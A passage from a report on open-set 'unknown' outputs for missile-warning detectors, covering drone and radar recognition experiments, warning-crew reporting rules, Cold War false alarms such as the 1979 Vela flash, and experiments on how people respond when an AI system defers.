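| Same network with Generative OpenMax | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| S3R | 90.9% | 99.2% |
| UIOS | 95.1% | 93.9% |

S3R, an earlier detector for drone signals, rejected nearly every novel signal, but for three known drones it labelled fewer than 80% of the signals correctly. The same problem could affect one or two missile types without being visible in an average false-unknown rate.

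The new method's false-unknown rate was about 4.8%, calculated from the precision figures that Gao and colleagues report. Almost all of its errors on known signals were therefore false unknowns, and it hardly ever confused one known drone with another. Before the unknown output was added, the network labelled 99.4% of known signals correctly.

In the test, about a fifth of the signals were novel, and 84% of the "unknown" outputs were correct. If only one signal in 1,000 were novel, the same error rates would produce about 50 false "unknown" outputs for every correct one.

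The drones transmit in bursts, so some slices of the recordings contained little but background noise. When the researchers left these slices in, the share of novel signals rejected fell from 96% to 65%, while accuracy on known signals hardly changed. A nearly silent slice from an unknown drone probably looks much like the known "background" class, so it is reasonable for the network to classify it as familiar. The researchers also excluded recordings of drones at medium and long distances because many of those signals were too weak to use. A warning radar cannot exclude faint echoes, since an object's first detection is often its faintest.

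### How a known object comes to look new

The drone test used noisy data for both training and testing. Noise that appears only after training has a different effect, because it pushes known objects outside the region the detector learned to accept.

In the earlier example, a distance score that uses three features, each divided by its usual scatter, flags about 1% of known objects at a cut-off of 3.4. If noise then adds as much scatter again, the score flags about 13% of known objects, although the objects themselves have not changed.

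Engineers could raise the cut-off to 4.8 to restore the 1% rate. But the detector would then miss a novel object that differs from the known class by 6 in one feature about 13% of the time, up from 0.2% before the noise. Noise can therefore raise either error rate, depending on the cut-off. A detector could also estimate the signal-to-noise ratio of each echo and use a separate cut-off for each level, so that clear echoes keep the lower one.

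Real radar backgrounds make this harder because they change. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) explains that clutter (unwanted echoes from the sea, land or weather) varies with distance, Doppler shift and time, and that conventional detectors lose control of their false-alarm rate when the clutter departs from the assumed model. The paper proposes learning the background from target-free data and flagging whatever does not fit. This kind of out-of-distribution flag means that an object may be present, so even a familiar missile should trigger it. Crews therefore need to know whether an out-of-distribution flag is based on a comparison with empty background or with known missiles.

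A change in viewing angle shifts the features of an echo rather than just adding scatter. A 12 m missile seen end-on covers four range slices of 3 m each. Turned 60 degrees from the line of sight, it covers 12 × cos 60° = 6 m, or two slices, about the same as the cruise missile seen end-on. If the new angle shifts one of the three features in the example by 3 standard deviations, the false-unknown rate rises from 1% to about 48%.

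Averaging more measurements reduces errors from noise but helps much less with errors from an unfamiliar viewing angle. Averaging four looks with independent noise would reduce the false-unknown rate from 13% to about 3%, but four looks from the same unfamiliar angle would all be shifted the same way. Looks from different angles provide more information. In *Open-set HRRP Target Recognition Method Based on Joint Dynamic Sparse Representation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) try to rebuild several range profiles of one object from stored examples of each known class, then check whether the errors are typical of a correct match. The method did better than other open-set methods on range profiles derived from MSTAR images. A missile's angle to the radar changes as it flies, so the radar could collect different views without extra equipment, though it might have to wait for them.

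None of these tests shows how often an unfamiliar angle causes a false unknown. The usual MSTAR experiment trains on images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and tests at 15 degrees, a small change. In the range-profile test, the examples and the test profiles of each target came from the same simulated range of angles. A missile launched from a new site, or on an unusually high trajectory, could face the radar at an angle missing from the archive.

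Simulated training data can cause a similar shift. A computer model of a missile may leave out small surface details, vibration or imperfections in the radar, and if it does this for every known type, all the real echoes could look slightly wrong to the detector. Xu and colleagues show a measured profile of a Boeing 737 beside a simulated one, but their error rates come entirely from simulated profiles. *仿真数据辅助的雷达HRRP小样本目标识别方法*, another Chinese study, combines simulated profiles of three aircraft (a Yak-42, a Cessna Citation and an An-26) with as few as ten measured profiles per aircraft. This is sensible for known classes that a radar has seen a few times, but a missile it has never observed has no measured profiles to correct the simulation. The missile's first real launch could therefore produce an "unknown" even though it was in the catalogue.

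### Where to find example outliers

These tests used simulated and generated signals, which leaves open what developers should use as examples of "unknown" in training. In *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*, Sisti and Bennette (2022) compared ways of obtaining such examples and made recommendations for overhead imagery and SAR. They note that many open-set methods need features that separate known from unknown objects, and that training with outliers can help a network learn these features when engineers cannot find them by hand.

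Developers can blend known classes, as in the ZSU-23-4 test, or generate imitations and keep the ones a classifier gets wrong, as Gao and colleagues did. *A comprehensive framework for out of distribution detection* (2025) describes a third approach, for SAR images, that generates artificial points in sparse areas near class boundaries and then adds noise to them. This approach rejected outliers better than existing methods did on several SAR datasets.

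How developers use the outliers seems to matter as much as their source. Generative OpenMax retrains the whole network on generated signals, and in the drone test it rejected slightly fewer novel signals than ordinary OpenMax, which uses no outliers. Gao and colleagues found that the retrained network had learned to distinguish generated signals from all real signals, including novel ones. When the feature layers were frozen, the generated signals overlapped with the novel signals and became useful.

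The range-profile test gives stronger reason for caution. PEELER and GEL both train with stand-ins for unknown classes, yet with the missile and decoy withheld, one had an AUROC of 0.256 and the other 0.920. With the arbitrary pair withheld instead, PEELER did better than GEL. Xu and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, object that stand-ins may not resemble the real unknowns.

Satellites and debris are probably the easiest real outliers for a warning radar to collect, since it can record them in large numbers. Training on them would mostly help the detector flag objects very unlike the training classes. To prepare it for a modified missile, developers could simulate known missiles with a different length, shape or spin. They could also include unmodified missiles seen from many angles, so that the detector does not learn to treat an unusual angle as a sign of novelty.

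### What a warning radar would need

Xu and colleagues show in simulation that a detector can reject a small missile after seeing only ten examples of each known class. Gao and colleagues found that a detector can reject most new transmitters when real signals are strong. But both tests had false-unknown rates of around 5%. At that rate, a radar that made 10,000 tracks a day would produce about 500 false unknowns daily. A warning centre would need results at a much lower rate, on measured echoes, including weak signals and unfamiliar angles.

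It would also need results for whole tracks. The drone detector evaluates a three-millisecond slice of signal, and the range-profile detector evaluates one profile at a time. If a radar looked at a known missile 20 times and each look had an independent 5% chance of a false unknown, the chance of at least one during the track would be 64%. Requiring the same result from several looks would remove many of these errors, but successive looks come from nearly the same angle, so the same error would often recur.

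Gao and colleagues also assume that only one drone is transmitting at a time, and they leave overlapping signals for future work. But a ballistic missile can separate into a warhead, a spent stage, fragments and decoys, so a radar may have to sort out several echoes before it can test whether any of them is new.

An adversary can also keep some new kinds of signal out of all peacetime recordings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSCJC*, a study of radar jamming, that some types of jamming may appear only in wartime. Tests that withhold known types from training cannot show how a detector would respond to these wartime types, and a radar might encounter new jamming and a new missile in the same attack.

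## What deployed warning systems have done with unfamiliar events

Warning crews dealt with unfamiliar detections long before anyone proposed an "unknown" output. Their reporting rules and past false alarms are the best public guide to how they might treat such an output.

### What a crew can report

The fullest public list of reporting categories is in US Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), a redacted directive on warning for forces abroad. Besides missiles, crews could report two other kinds of infrared detection, "IR special events" and "slow walkers". IR special events were fires, explosions and other events of interest, but the released text doesn't define slow walkers.

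A "slow walker" is probably a heat source that moves more slowly than a missile, such as a jet using its afterburner. This reading is based partly on Project Fast Walker, which used warning satellites' infrared data on Soviet Backfire bombers. Hayes cites the historian Jeffrey Richelson in an endnote on the project. Hayes guesses that the "walkers" in American warning centres are staff who carry information between consoles, but that is unlikely, at least for slow walkers, because they appear in the 2004 directive as a type of message.

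Neither category suits an unfamiliar rocket. "Other events of interest" could cover almost anything, but a commander who received a message in the same category as fires would have little reason to think a missile might be in flight. The closest match to an unknown output is a heading for "anomalous events" in the directive's sample situation report. Crews filed that report daily, so an entry there would probably have come too late to act on. The redacted passages may describe a faster way to report such an event.

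Events without a label still left a record. Staff could request a search of the stored satellite data for an event such as an aircraft accident by giving a place and a 30-minute window. The reply gave the maximum intensity each satellite had measured and whether the source had moved.

Crews could warn people about a missile without naming its type. The first voice report gave the nearest country to the launch, whether there was one missile or several, the direction of flight, the areas at risk and the earliest time of impact. A crew could have given most of this for a rocket it had never seen. The crew would still have had to choose a broad class, because crews reported no areas at risk for space launches or long-range missiles.

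Even so, the system depended heavily on its catalogue. Strategic Command defined reportable missile events as the missile types one of its offices had identified, and it based its guidelines for judging whether an event was valid on past launches. When a new weapon appeared, staff were supposed to add a profile for it quickly.

### Whether withholding a label counts as an error

An operator's willingness to use an unknown output will depend partly on what the command treats as a mistake. SI 534-16, the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, defines three relevant errors. A false report is a released report of a missile event that fails the release criteria or did not occur. A mission failure occurs when the operator does not release an event that meets the criteria. Event mistyping means putting an event in the wrong category in the final report.

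If the definitions are read literally, an operator is safer not reporting a new rocket that burns too briefly to meet the criteria, which remain secret. Under the 2011 wording, reporting it would count as a false report even though the rocket is real, while staying silent would not count as a mission failure because the event did not meet the criteria.

Under the 2004 wording, a report was false only if it failed the criteria *and* described something that had not occurred, so a correct report of an unusual launch was not an error. The change from "and" to "or" affects the events that engineers design unknown outputs to flag, but it may only be loose drafting, and nothing public shows how commanders apply it.

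If the new rocket does meet the criteria, the operator has to report the launch, and only its type is left to decide. Mistyping counts as an error only in the final report, and crews must send updates as they learn more. An operator can therefore report the most likely known type and correct it later without committing an error. Leaving the type open in the final report doesn't appear to be mistyping either, since the released part of the definition covers only reporting one category as another. However, part of the definition is redacted, and the message format may not allow a blank. An uncertain operator probably has more reason to send a provisional label than none.

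The pressure also depends on who receives the warning. Strategic warning supports decisions about nuclear weapons, and Strategic Command requires it to be "unambiguous". An unknown output can't meet that standard by itself, so staff would have to identify the event or withhold the output until another sensor helped identify it. Hayes considers the standard unrealistic because real information is usually degraded.

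Regional commanders, who accept more false reports to get warnings sooner, would probably want to hear about an unidentified launch at once. The Missile Warning Center, which verifies these events, must give them a "worst case" and point out any information it knows to be false, so it would make sense to treat an unidentified missile as the most dangerous type it could plausibly be. The same satellites and control station serve both regional and strategic warning, so a single unknown output could reach a regional command as a launch report while strategic warning staff were still waiting for radar data.

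### How often crews face unclear events

Most unclear events never become public, but NORAD's Cold War records give an idea of how many there were. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of emergency telephone conference. Duty officers at the main command posts hold a missile display conference to evaluate a detection. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would include the president, but nobody had convened one by 1980.

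Hayes reprints NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983:

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences to evaluate a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, crews evaluated 999 possible threats. Six led to a threat assessment conference, and none was an attack. In 1983, crews held about nine routine conferences a day and evaluated a possible threat roughly every day and a half. The counts rose partly because sensors became more sensitive, the Soviet Union tested more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs changed the rules for holding a conference, so they are only a rough measure of how often the data were unclear.

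The counts also leave out events that nobody thought worth discussing. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites compared each infrared signature with those of Soviet missiles they had observed before, and staff had to evaluate any detection that looked too much like a long-range missile to ignore. By that logic, a fire that resembled a Soviet missile could lead to a conference, while a real launch that resembled nothing in the records might not.

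### The Vela flash

American analysts once kept an informal category for unexplained signals from the Vela satellites, which the United States launched between 1963 and 1970 to detect nuclear explosions above ground. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) gives the most detailed public analysis of what happened when analysts put an important signal in that category.

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice. The fireball shines brightly until the shock wave around it becomes opaque and hides the hot interior. As the shock wave expands and cools, it becomes transparent again and the light returns. The second flash lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99% of the energy. Natural processes might match the brightness or the timing of this pattern, but not both.

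Each satellite carried two light sensors, one more sensitive than the other. Lightning, cosmic rays and other non-nuclear causes triggered them hundreds of thousands of times. A small number of signals had no clear explanation, and analysts called these the "zoo". Estimates of their number range from about 70 to several hundred.

On 22 September 1979, the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash from somewhere over the South Atlantic or Indian Ocean. The light reached its minimum after 5 milliseconds and its second peak after 53. This timing fits a small nuclear explosion of one or two kilotons.

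The White House appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to examine the signal. In May 1980 they concluded that it was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". Their main reason was a mismatch between the two sensors. Both sensors have the same view of a distant light source, so each reading on one should always correspond to a particular reading on the other. The readings from the first flash did correspond in this way, and they matched those from 12 earlier explosions that the satellite had recorded. The readings from the second flash stopped corresponding, as might happen if the source were close to the satellite and the sensors had different views of it.

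The panel thought the signal was more likely a "zoo event", meaning a signal of unknown origin, than an explosion. It suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off particles, which then reflected sunlight into the sensors. It was also unconvinced by the other evidence for an explosion.

A modern detector that classified events by the timing of the flashes would have labelled this one a nuclear explosion, while one that used a distance score comparing the two sensors would have output "unknown". Both results would have been reasonable, because the signal fit the known class in its timing but not in how the two sensors' readings compared.

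### The case against the zoo

Wright and De Geer argue that the 1979 flash was also a poor match for the zoo signals. As far as published records show, no zoo signal had the correct double flash in both sensors. None had a first peak like that of a confirmed explosion. The 1979 signal lasted 380 milliseconds, while none of the 83 zoo signals in one study lasted much more than 300. The two sensors' readings of zoo signals also usually differed from the start, whereas in 1979 they matched closely throughout the first flash.

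One of Wright and De Geer's calculations is weak evidence that the 1979 signal was unusual. Of the 83 zoo signals, about 39 were no brighter than the upper limit of a range around the 1979 flash, and three lasted more than 100 milliseconds. Wright and De Geer say that both properties would occur together in about one in 5,000 zoo signals. But if brightness and duration are independent, the probability is 39/83 × 3/83, or 1.7%, which is about one in 59, so the combination would not be especially rare. The shape of the flashes is much better evidence that the signal was unusual.

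They also offer an explanation for the mismatch between the sensors. The sensors normally corrected for background light, but the correction stopped once a signal triggered them, so later changes in the background added to the reading. In earlier explosions this effect usually became noticeable after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel cut off its 12 comparison signals where it began. Tests after the 1979 event showed that on this ageing satellite the effect could begin after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and in one case after two. The second flash peaked at 53 milliseconds, so the effect could have distorted it.

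The panel had no recent complete recording of a nuclear explosion to compare with the 1979 flash. Vela 6911's last one was seven years old, because a memory fault had erased the later part of every nuclear signal from July 1972 to March 1978. Between the end of the fault and the flash, the satellite detected only one confirmed explosion, which was too faint to trigger its less sensitive sensor. If Wright and De Geer are right, the flash was a case of covariate shift, in which a known class looked unfamiliar because the sensor had changed.

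The meteoroid explanation has problems of its own. Solar panels covered 24 of the satellite's 26 sides, and only the six panels next to the sensors could have sent debris promptly into the sensors' view. Most of the material from an impact on those six would have flown away from the sensors. The review panel never produced a model of an impact that reproduced the two flashes. Other analysts tried to explain the flashes with two meteoroids, but estimated that two would pass within the required 10 milliseconds of each other once in a billion years.

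The nuclear explanation also needs some special assumptions. Nobody measured how the background light changed during the flash. The first flash rose unusually slowly, which modellers could explain only by assuming that several tonnes of material surrounded the bomb. When they tried to match the readings from both sensors, they got an implausible but not impossible bomb. They got a consistent result when they used only the less sensitive sensor.

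Evidence from other sources did not settle the question. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) recounts that air sampling found no fallout and that a report of fallout in New Zealand rain proved false. But the Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sounds from that day to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa, and a defence intelligence official said that such signals were unique to nuclear explosions at sea. Burr and Cohen favour a nuclear test, most likely by Israel, but acknowledge that the debate remains open.

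### How "unexplained" came to mean "probably harmless"

The zoo made the flash easier to dismiss because the category was defined only as signals without an explanation. Analysts can test whether a signal is lightning because lightning has a typical duration and shape. But no measurement could rule a signal out of the zoo, and any odd feature could count as a reason to put it there.

The zoo's record was also less reassuring than it looked, because nobody had identified the cause of most earlier zoo signals, though none had been shown to come from a nuclear explosion. If none of about 100 signals had the full nuclear pattern, the true share that would have it could be anywhere from zero to about 3%. The zoo would have been a reasonable explanation for the 1979 flash if that share were 3%, but a very poor one if it were one in a million. The panel said that it could not calculate the likelihood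 of an explosion.

Later experiments suggest that at least some of the zoo signals came from meteoroids hitting the inside of the sensors' sunshades. In the 1990s, two American laboratories fired tiny particles at the sunshade material, and the impacts produced flashes that rose as quickly as many zoo signals. Such impacts do not easily explain signals that appeared in both sensors, and the 1979 flash rose more slowly. "Unexplained" signals can therefore have different causes, so finding the cause of one does little to explain another.

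The choice of explanation also had political consequences. President Carter had just negotiated a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, and confirmation of an Israeli test could have forced him to consider sanctions. Burr and Cohen report that Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, limited the panel to technical questions, asking it to look for natural causes and consider whether the signal was a false alarm. The intelligence official who cited the underwater sounds called the panel's report a "whitewash".

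That accusation does not prove that the scientists were biased. One member, Richard Garwin, first put the odds at two to one in favour of an explosion, then changed his mind. Another, Wolfgang Panofsky, called the conclusion a "Scotch verdict", meaning that the case for an explosion was unproven. That is weaker than the panel's "probably not". An unknown category lets people make this kind of shift, especially when one possible explanation would be very inconvenient.

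A missile-warning crew would have minutes to judge an unknown output, whereas the panel had months to study a single signal. Most of the crew's past unknown outputs would probably have been reflections, sensor faults and other harmless events. The crew would therefore be even more tempted than the panel to assume the next one was harmless too.

### Harmless objects that looked like missiles

In several well-known false alarms, the sensors detected something real and the system classified it as a missile. Whether an "unknown" output would have helped depends on what the system measured.

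In October 1960, a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) notes that staff quickly recognised the report as false. A radar signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. If a radar sends more pulses in that time, it can match the echo to a later pulse and place the object much too close.

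The Moon is a clear example of far novelty. Because it is so large, its echo can spread over more than 11 milliseconds, while the echo from a 12 m missile spreads over less than a tenth of a microsecond. A detector that measured this spread would almost certainly have output "unknown", but one that used only the calculated distance and direction might not have.

On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported a missile launch from a submarine. According to Hart and Goldwater, the radar had detected a rocket body in low orbit that was about to fall back to Earth. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, got a call about it at four in the morning. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he recalls wondering how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

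It is less certain that a detector would have output "unknown" in this case. An object in low orbit travels at nearly 8 km per second, while a missile with a range of 2,400 km needs only about 4.4 km per second, so a detector with a good measurement of speed should have rejected the missile label. But a falling rocket body no longer follows its catalogued orbit closely, so it might have matched neither a satellite nor a missile well. With a short or noisy track, the detector could easily have assigned the wrong label.

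The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its warning satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the reports false. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. A detector that tracked brightness over time might have distinguished the reflections from burning rocket motors, but one that checked only for bright points in the right places would probably have labelled them as missiles.

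Petrov doubted the warning partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and partly because Soviet radars had not confirmed the launches. He was right, but a real attack may not fit what the defender expects. The lack of radar confirmation is a better reason for doubt, provided that the radars should already have been able to detect the missiles.

### False data inside the warning network

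An unknown output on a sensor cannot catch an error that enters the system after the sensor. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Archive, software that simulated an attack had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, leaves out this uncertainty.

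Since the simulation resembled a real attack, the useful evidence was that the satellites and radars themselves were not reporting launches.

The false alarms of June 1980 were different because the data made little sense. A faulty circuit at NORAD randomly replaced zeros with twos in messages that gave the number of attacking missiles. On 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. The screens cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, while the Pentagon received different numbers.

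Hart and Goldwater report that staff recognised the error because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and the command posts were receiving different information. A detector trained on the normal progress of an attack might also have output "unknown", but only if it examined the messages arriving at the command posts. The fault was in the equipment that sent those messages, so a detector examining infrared data would have had nothing to flag.

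The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater were also concerned that staff might become so absorbed in explaining strange data that they would handle a real attack badly. They asked whether crews could have recognised an attack that began just after the false messages. An unknown output could cause the same problem if it led a crew to investigate the detector while an unfamiliar missile was in flight.

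### Real rockets on unexpected paths

In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, north-east of Japan, during a training exercise. American crews had seen launches from there before, but the predicted impact area for one missile, called its threat fan, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, wrote that the resulting conference ended after five minutes, when staff determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. He mentions two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater say four.

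A detector that classifies missiles by type should not have output "unknown", because these were SS-N-6s, a familiar Soviet missile. An out-of-distribution flag on the flight path might have fired, but it would have added little to the unusual threat fan already on the screen. The crew knew what the missiles were and needed to know where they were going, which they learned from a few more minutes of tracking.

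The closest historical match to an unfamiliar new rocket is probably the four-stage research rocket that scientists launched from Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets Russian radar crews were used to seeing from Norway, and its early flight resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose staff activated the case he would have used to authorise a nuclear response. After several minutes, the Russians could see that the rocket was not heading for their territory.

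This was near novelty, and a detector might well have labeled the rocket a missile with high confidence. An "unknown" output would have been correct but would not have shown whether the rocket was dangerous. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. According to Hayes, American procedures have a category for research rockets launched by the United States or cooperating countries, whose detection is "not expected but possible". Crews can use that category only if someone has told them about the launch.

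### Balloons and the speed filter

Warning systems sometimes discard unfamiliar objects before anyone has to identify them. In early 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed North America before an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said that NORAD had failed to detect earlier balloons. Its radars normally filtered out slow objects to keep clutter off the screens. A detector placed after that filter would not have received data on the balloons, so it could not have flagged them as unknown.

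NORAD then changed the filters to show slower and smaller objects. On 10, 11 and 12 February, American fighters shot down unidentified objects over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. President Biden later said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions. NORAD was now looking for such objects, which probably had not become more common. The Chinese balloon had also made an unidentified slow object seem much more threatening than it would have a month earlier.

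## Experiments on how people respond when a system declines to answer

The Vela panel leaned towards a harmless explanation for a signal it couldn't identify, but one case doesn't show how people usually react. Experiments are more informative because researchers can give many people the same problem and vary only the message on the screen.

These experiments test whether people who learn that a system has abstained decide exactly as they would with no system at all. Developers often assume this when they estimate how well a person and a detector would work together. They collect the person's answers and the detector's answers separately, then combine them. Suppose the detector handles 90 of 100 events and gets 98% of them right, and people working alone get 70% of the other ten right. If the assumption holds, the combined accuracy is 95.2%.

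### Wildlife photographs and four messages

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the effect of such messages with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About 70% of the photographs contain no animal, because heat or wind can also set off a camera. A model sorted the photographs into "animal" and "no animal". It deferred to a person on about 1% of them, when its score fell within a middle range where it was less likely than a person to be right. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it did not defer and 57.7% of those it did.

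The researchers selected 80 photographs on which the model had deferred, half of which it had guessed wrong, and showed them to 198 people recruited online. Each photograph came with no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's guess, or both the note and the guess. Every participant saw 20 photographs in each of these four conditions. The researchers did not tell participants that the model had deferred on all 80.

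Participants were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the note and 58.4% when they saw no message. The reported averages imply about 59% with both the note and the guess, and between 56% and 57% with the guess alone. Accuracy was therefore higher with the note and lower with the guess. Bondi and colleagues think the note may have led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they would need data such as response times to check this.

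The model's guess did harm because people and the model tended to struggle with the same photographs. With no message, people were right on about 66% of the photographs that the model had got right, and on about 51% of those it had got wrong. A correct guess could therefore improve only 34% of answers, while a wrong guess could spoil 51%. Correct guesses raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 8.7. Each figure is roughly one in six of the answers that could have changed, so wrong guesses were not much more persuasive than correct ones. People also followed the guess more often when they were unsure of their own answer.

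These figures imply that showing the guess would have improved accuracy only if the model had been right on more than about 63% of the deferred photographs. A detector's best guess at the type of a novel missile is always wrong.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs took the same survey, and the note helped both, although the combinations of messages affected them slightly differently. The study also lacks a true comparison with having no system, because photographs without a message were mixed in with the others and participants always knew that a model was involved.

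### Clinicians and withheld predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, did include cases with no AI. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, described in written cases. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each has its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of the three causes, so clinicians made three separate decisions about each patient.

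Each clinician first assessed three patients without AI. The next six cases came with a model's score for each possible cause, and three of these cases included at least one score that was probably misleading. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see "the model defers to you" in place of those scores. Before starting, the second group had to confirm that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

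The researchers chose which scores to withhold using the patients' known diagnoses, which a system in use would not have. They withheld 28 of the 135 scores, including a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. The table shows how clinicians did on the affected conditions. The last two rows divide clinicians by whether they had previously used a decision-support tool in their practice.

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Scores withheld |
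|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needed treatments missed, previous users | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Needed treatments missed, new users | 30% | 43% | 43% |

Withholding the scores prevented almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians missed 31 of every 100 needed treatments when they worked without AI and 42 when the model deferred, about as many as when it gave them a misleading score. The increase from 31 to 42 was statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 62% without AI and 55% with deferral, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that deferral made clinicians less accurate overall.

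Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had just confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the scores still on the screen may have made the other conditions come to mind more easily and therefore seem more likely, an effect called availability bias. The study can't separate the two. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, but in this study, finding a case harder did not make them more accurate.

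The difference between new and previous users offers some hope that training would help. Deferral raised the share of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among new users and by only 2 among previous users. But this was an exploratory analysis without significance tests, and only 37 previous users were in the group that saw deferrals. Previous users were also more likely to be older, male and physicians, any of which might explain the difference. Many of them had little experience, since 16 of the 37 said they rarely used such tools.

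This result means that, under Chow's rule, the loss from abstaining depends partly on how people react to the message. In the earlier example, abstaining had a loss of 5 and a missed attack had a loss of 1,000. If abstention made a crew miss 11 percentage points more of the real attacks, and the probability of attack were 5%, it would add an expected loss of 5.5, more than doubling the loss from abstaining.

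### Why deferral helped in one study and did harm in the other

The participants in the wildlife study had one question, and when the model deferred without giving a guess, nothing else on the screen suggested an answer. The clinicians had three questions and could often see a score for at least one of them. If the model gave pneumonia a high score and deferred on heart failure, pneumonia would explain why the patient was short of breath, and a busy clinician could easily stop without considering heart failure.

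The participants also differed in skill. People recruited online were right on 58% of the photographs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so they could probably improve by looking harder. Clinicians already had a routine for working through a patient's symptoms, and a partial set of scores may have disrupted it.

The contrast may also come partly from what the researchers measured. The main results of Bondi and colleagues don't separate missed animals from false sightings, so their participants could have missed more animals after a deferral and still been more accurate overall. Similarly, withholding scores improved the clinicians' accuracy without reducing the treatments they missed.

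A missile-warning display would probably resemble the clinicians' screen more than the wildlife survey. It might show a launch point, direction of flight and predicted impact area but not identify the missile type, or it might label four tracks and mark a fifth "unknown". If availability bias explains the clinicians' mistakes, a crew would be most likely to neglect the fifth track.

### Effects on later answers

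An abstention may also affect how people treat the system's next answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would give advice only when its input was likely to be useful, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

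The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skill. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, those who had experienced abstentions switched 53.3% of their answers to the recommendation, compared with 38.2% for those who always got advice. Among everyone else, the rate was 68.1% with abstentions and 73.4% without, a difference small enough to be chance. People's actual performance on the task before seeing advice did not predict how they responded to abstention.

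Abstention seems mainly to have stopped the self-rated experts from losing patience. On questions they had first answered wrongly, those who always got advice accepted it less and less, from 56.7% of the time down to 41.4%. Those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted advice slightly more often than before. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constantly comparing advice with one's own judgment is tiring, and that abstention gives experts a rest. The self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance. Most of the increase remains unexplained.

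Members of a warning crew would probably rate themselves as experts, so occasional abstentions could make them more willing to accept the labels the detector does give. Greater acceptance was a benefit in the experiment because all the advice was correct. If the detector labeled a modified missile as an old one, a crew that trusted its labels more would be less likely to question the mistake.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to withholding help, using a program that estimates how often people would be wrong with and without extra information, such as a model's prediction. The program shows the information only where that should reduce errors enough to justify showing it. In two user studies, this worked as well as or better than letting participants choose when to see the information, depending on the task. People may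 have followed predictions less when these appeared automatically than when they had asked for them, which suggests that a crew might make better use of a detector's best guess if it had to request it. The program learns from records of how people decided similar cases with and without help, and no such records could exist for a missile that has never flown.

### When most referred cases are alike

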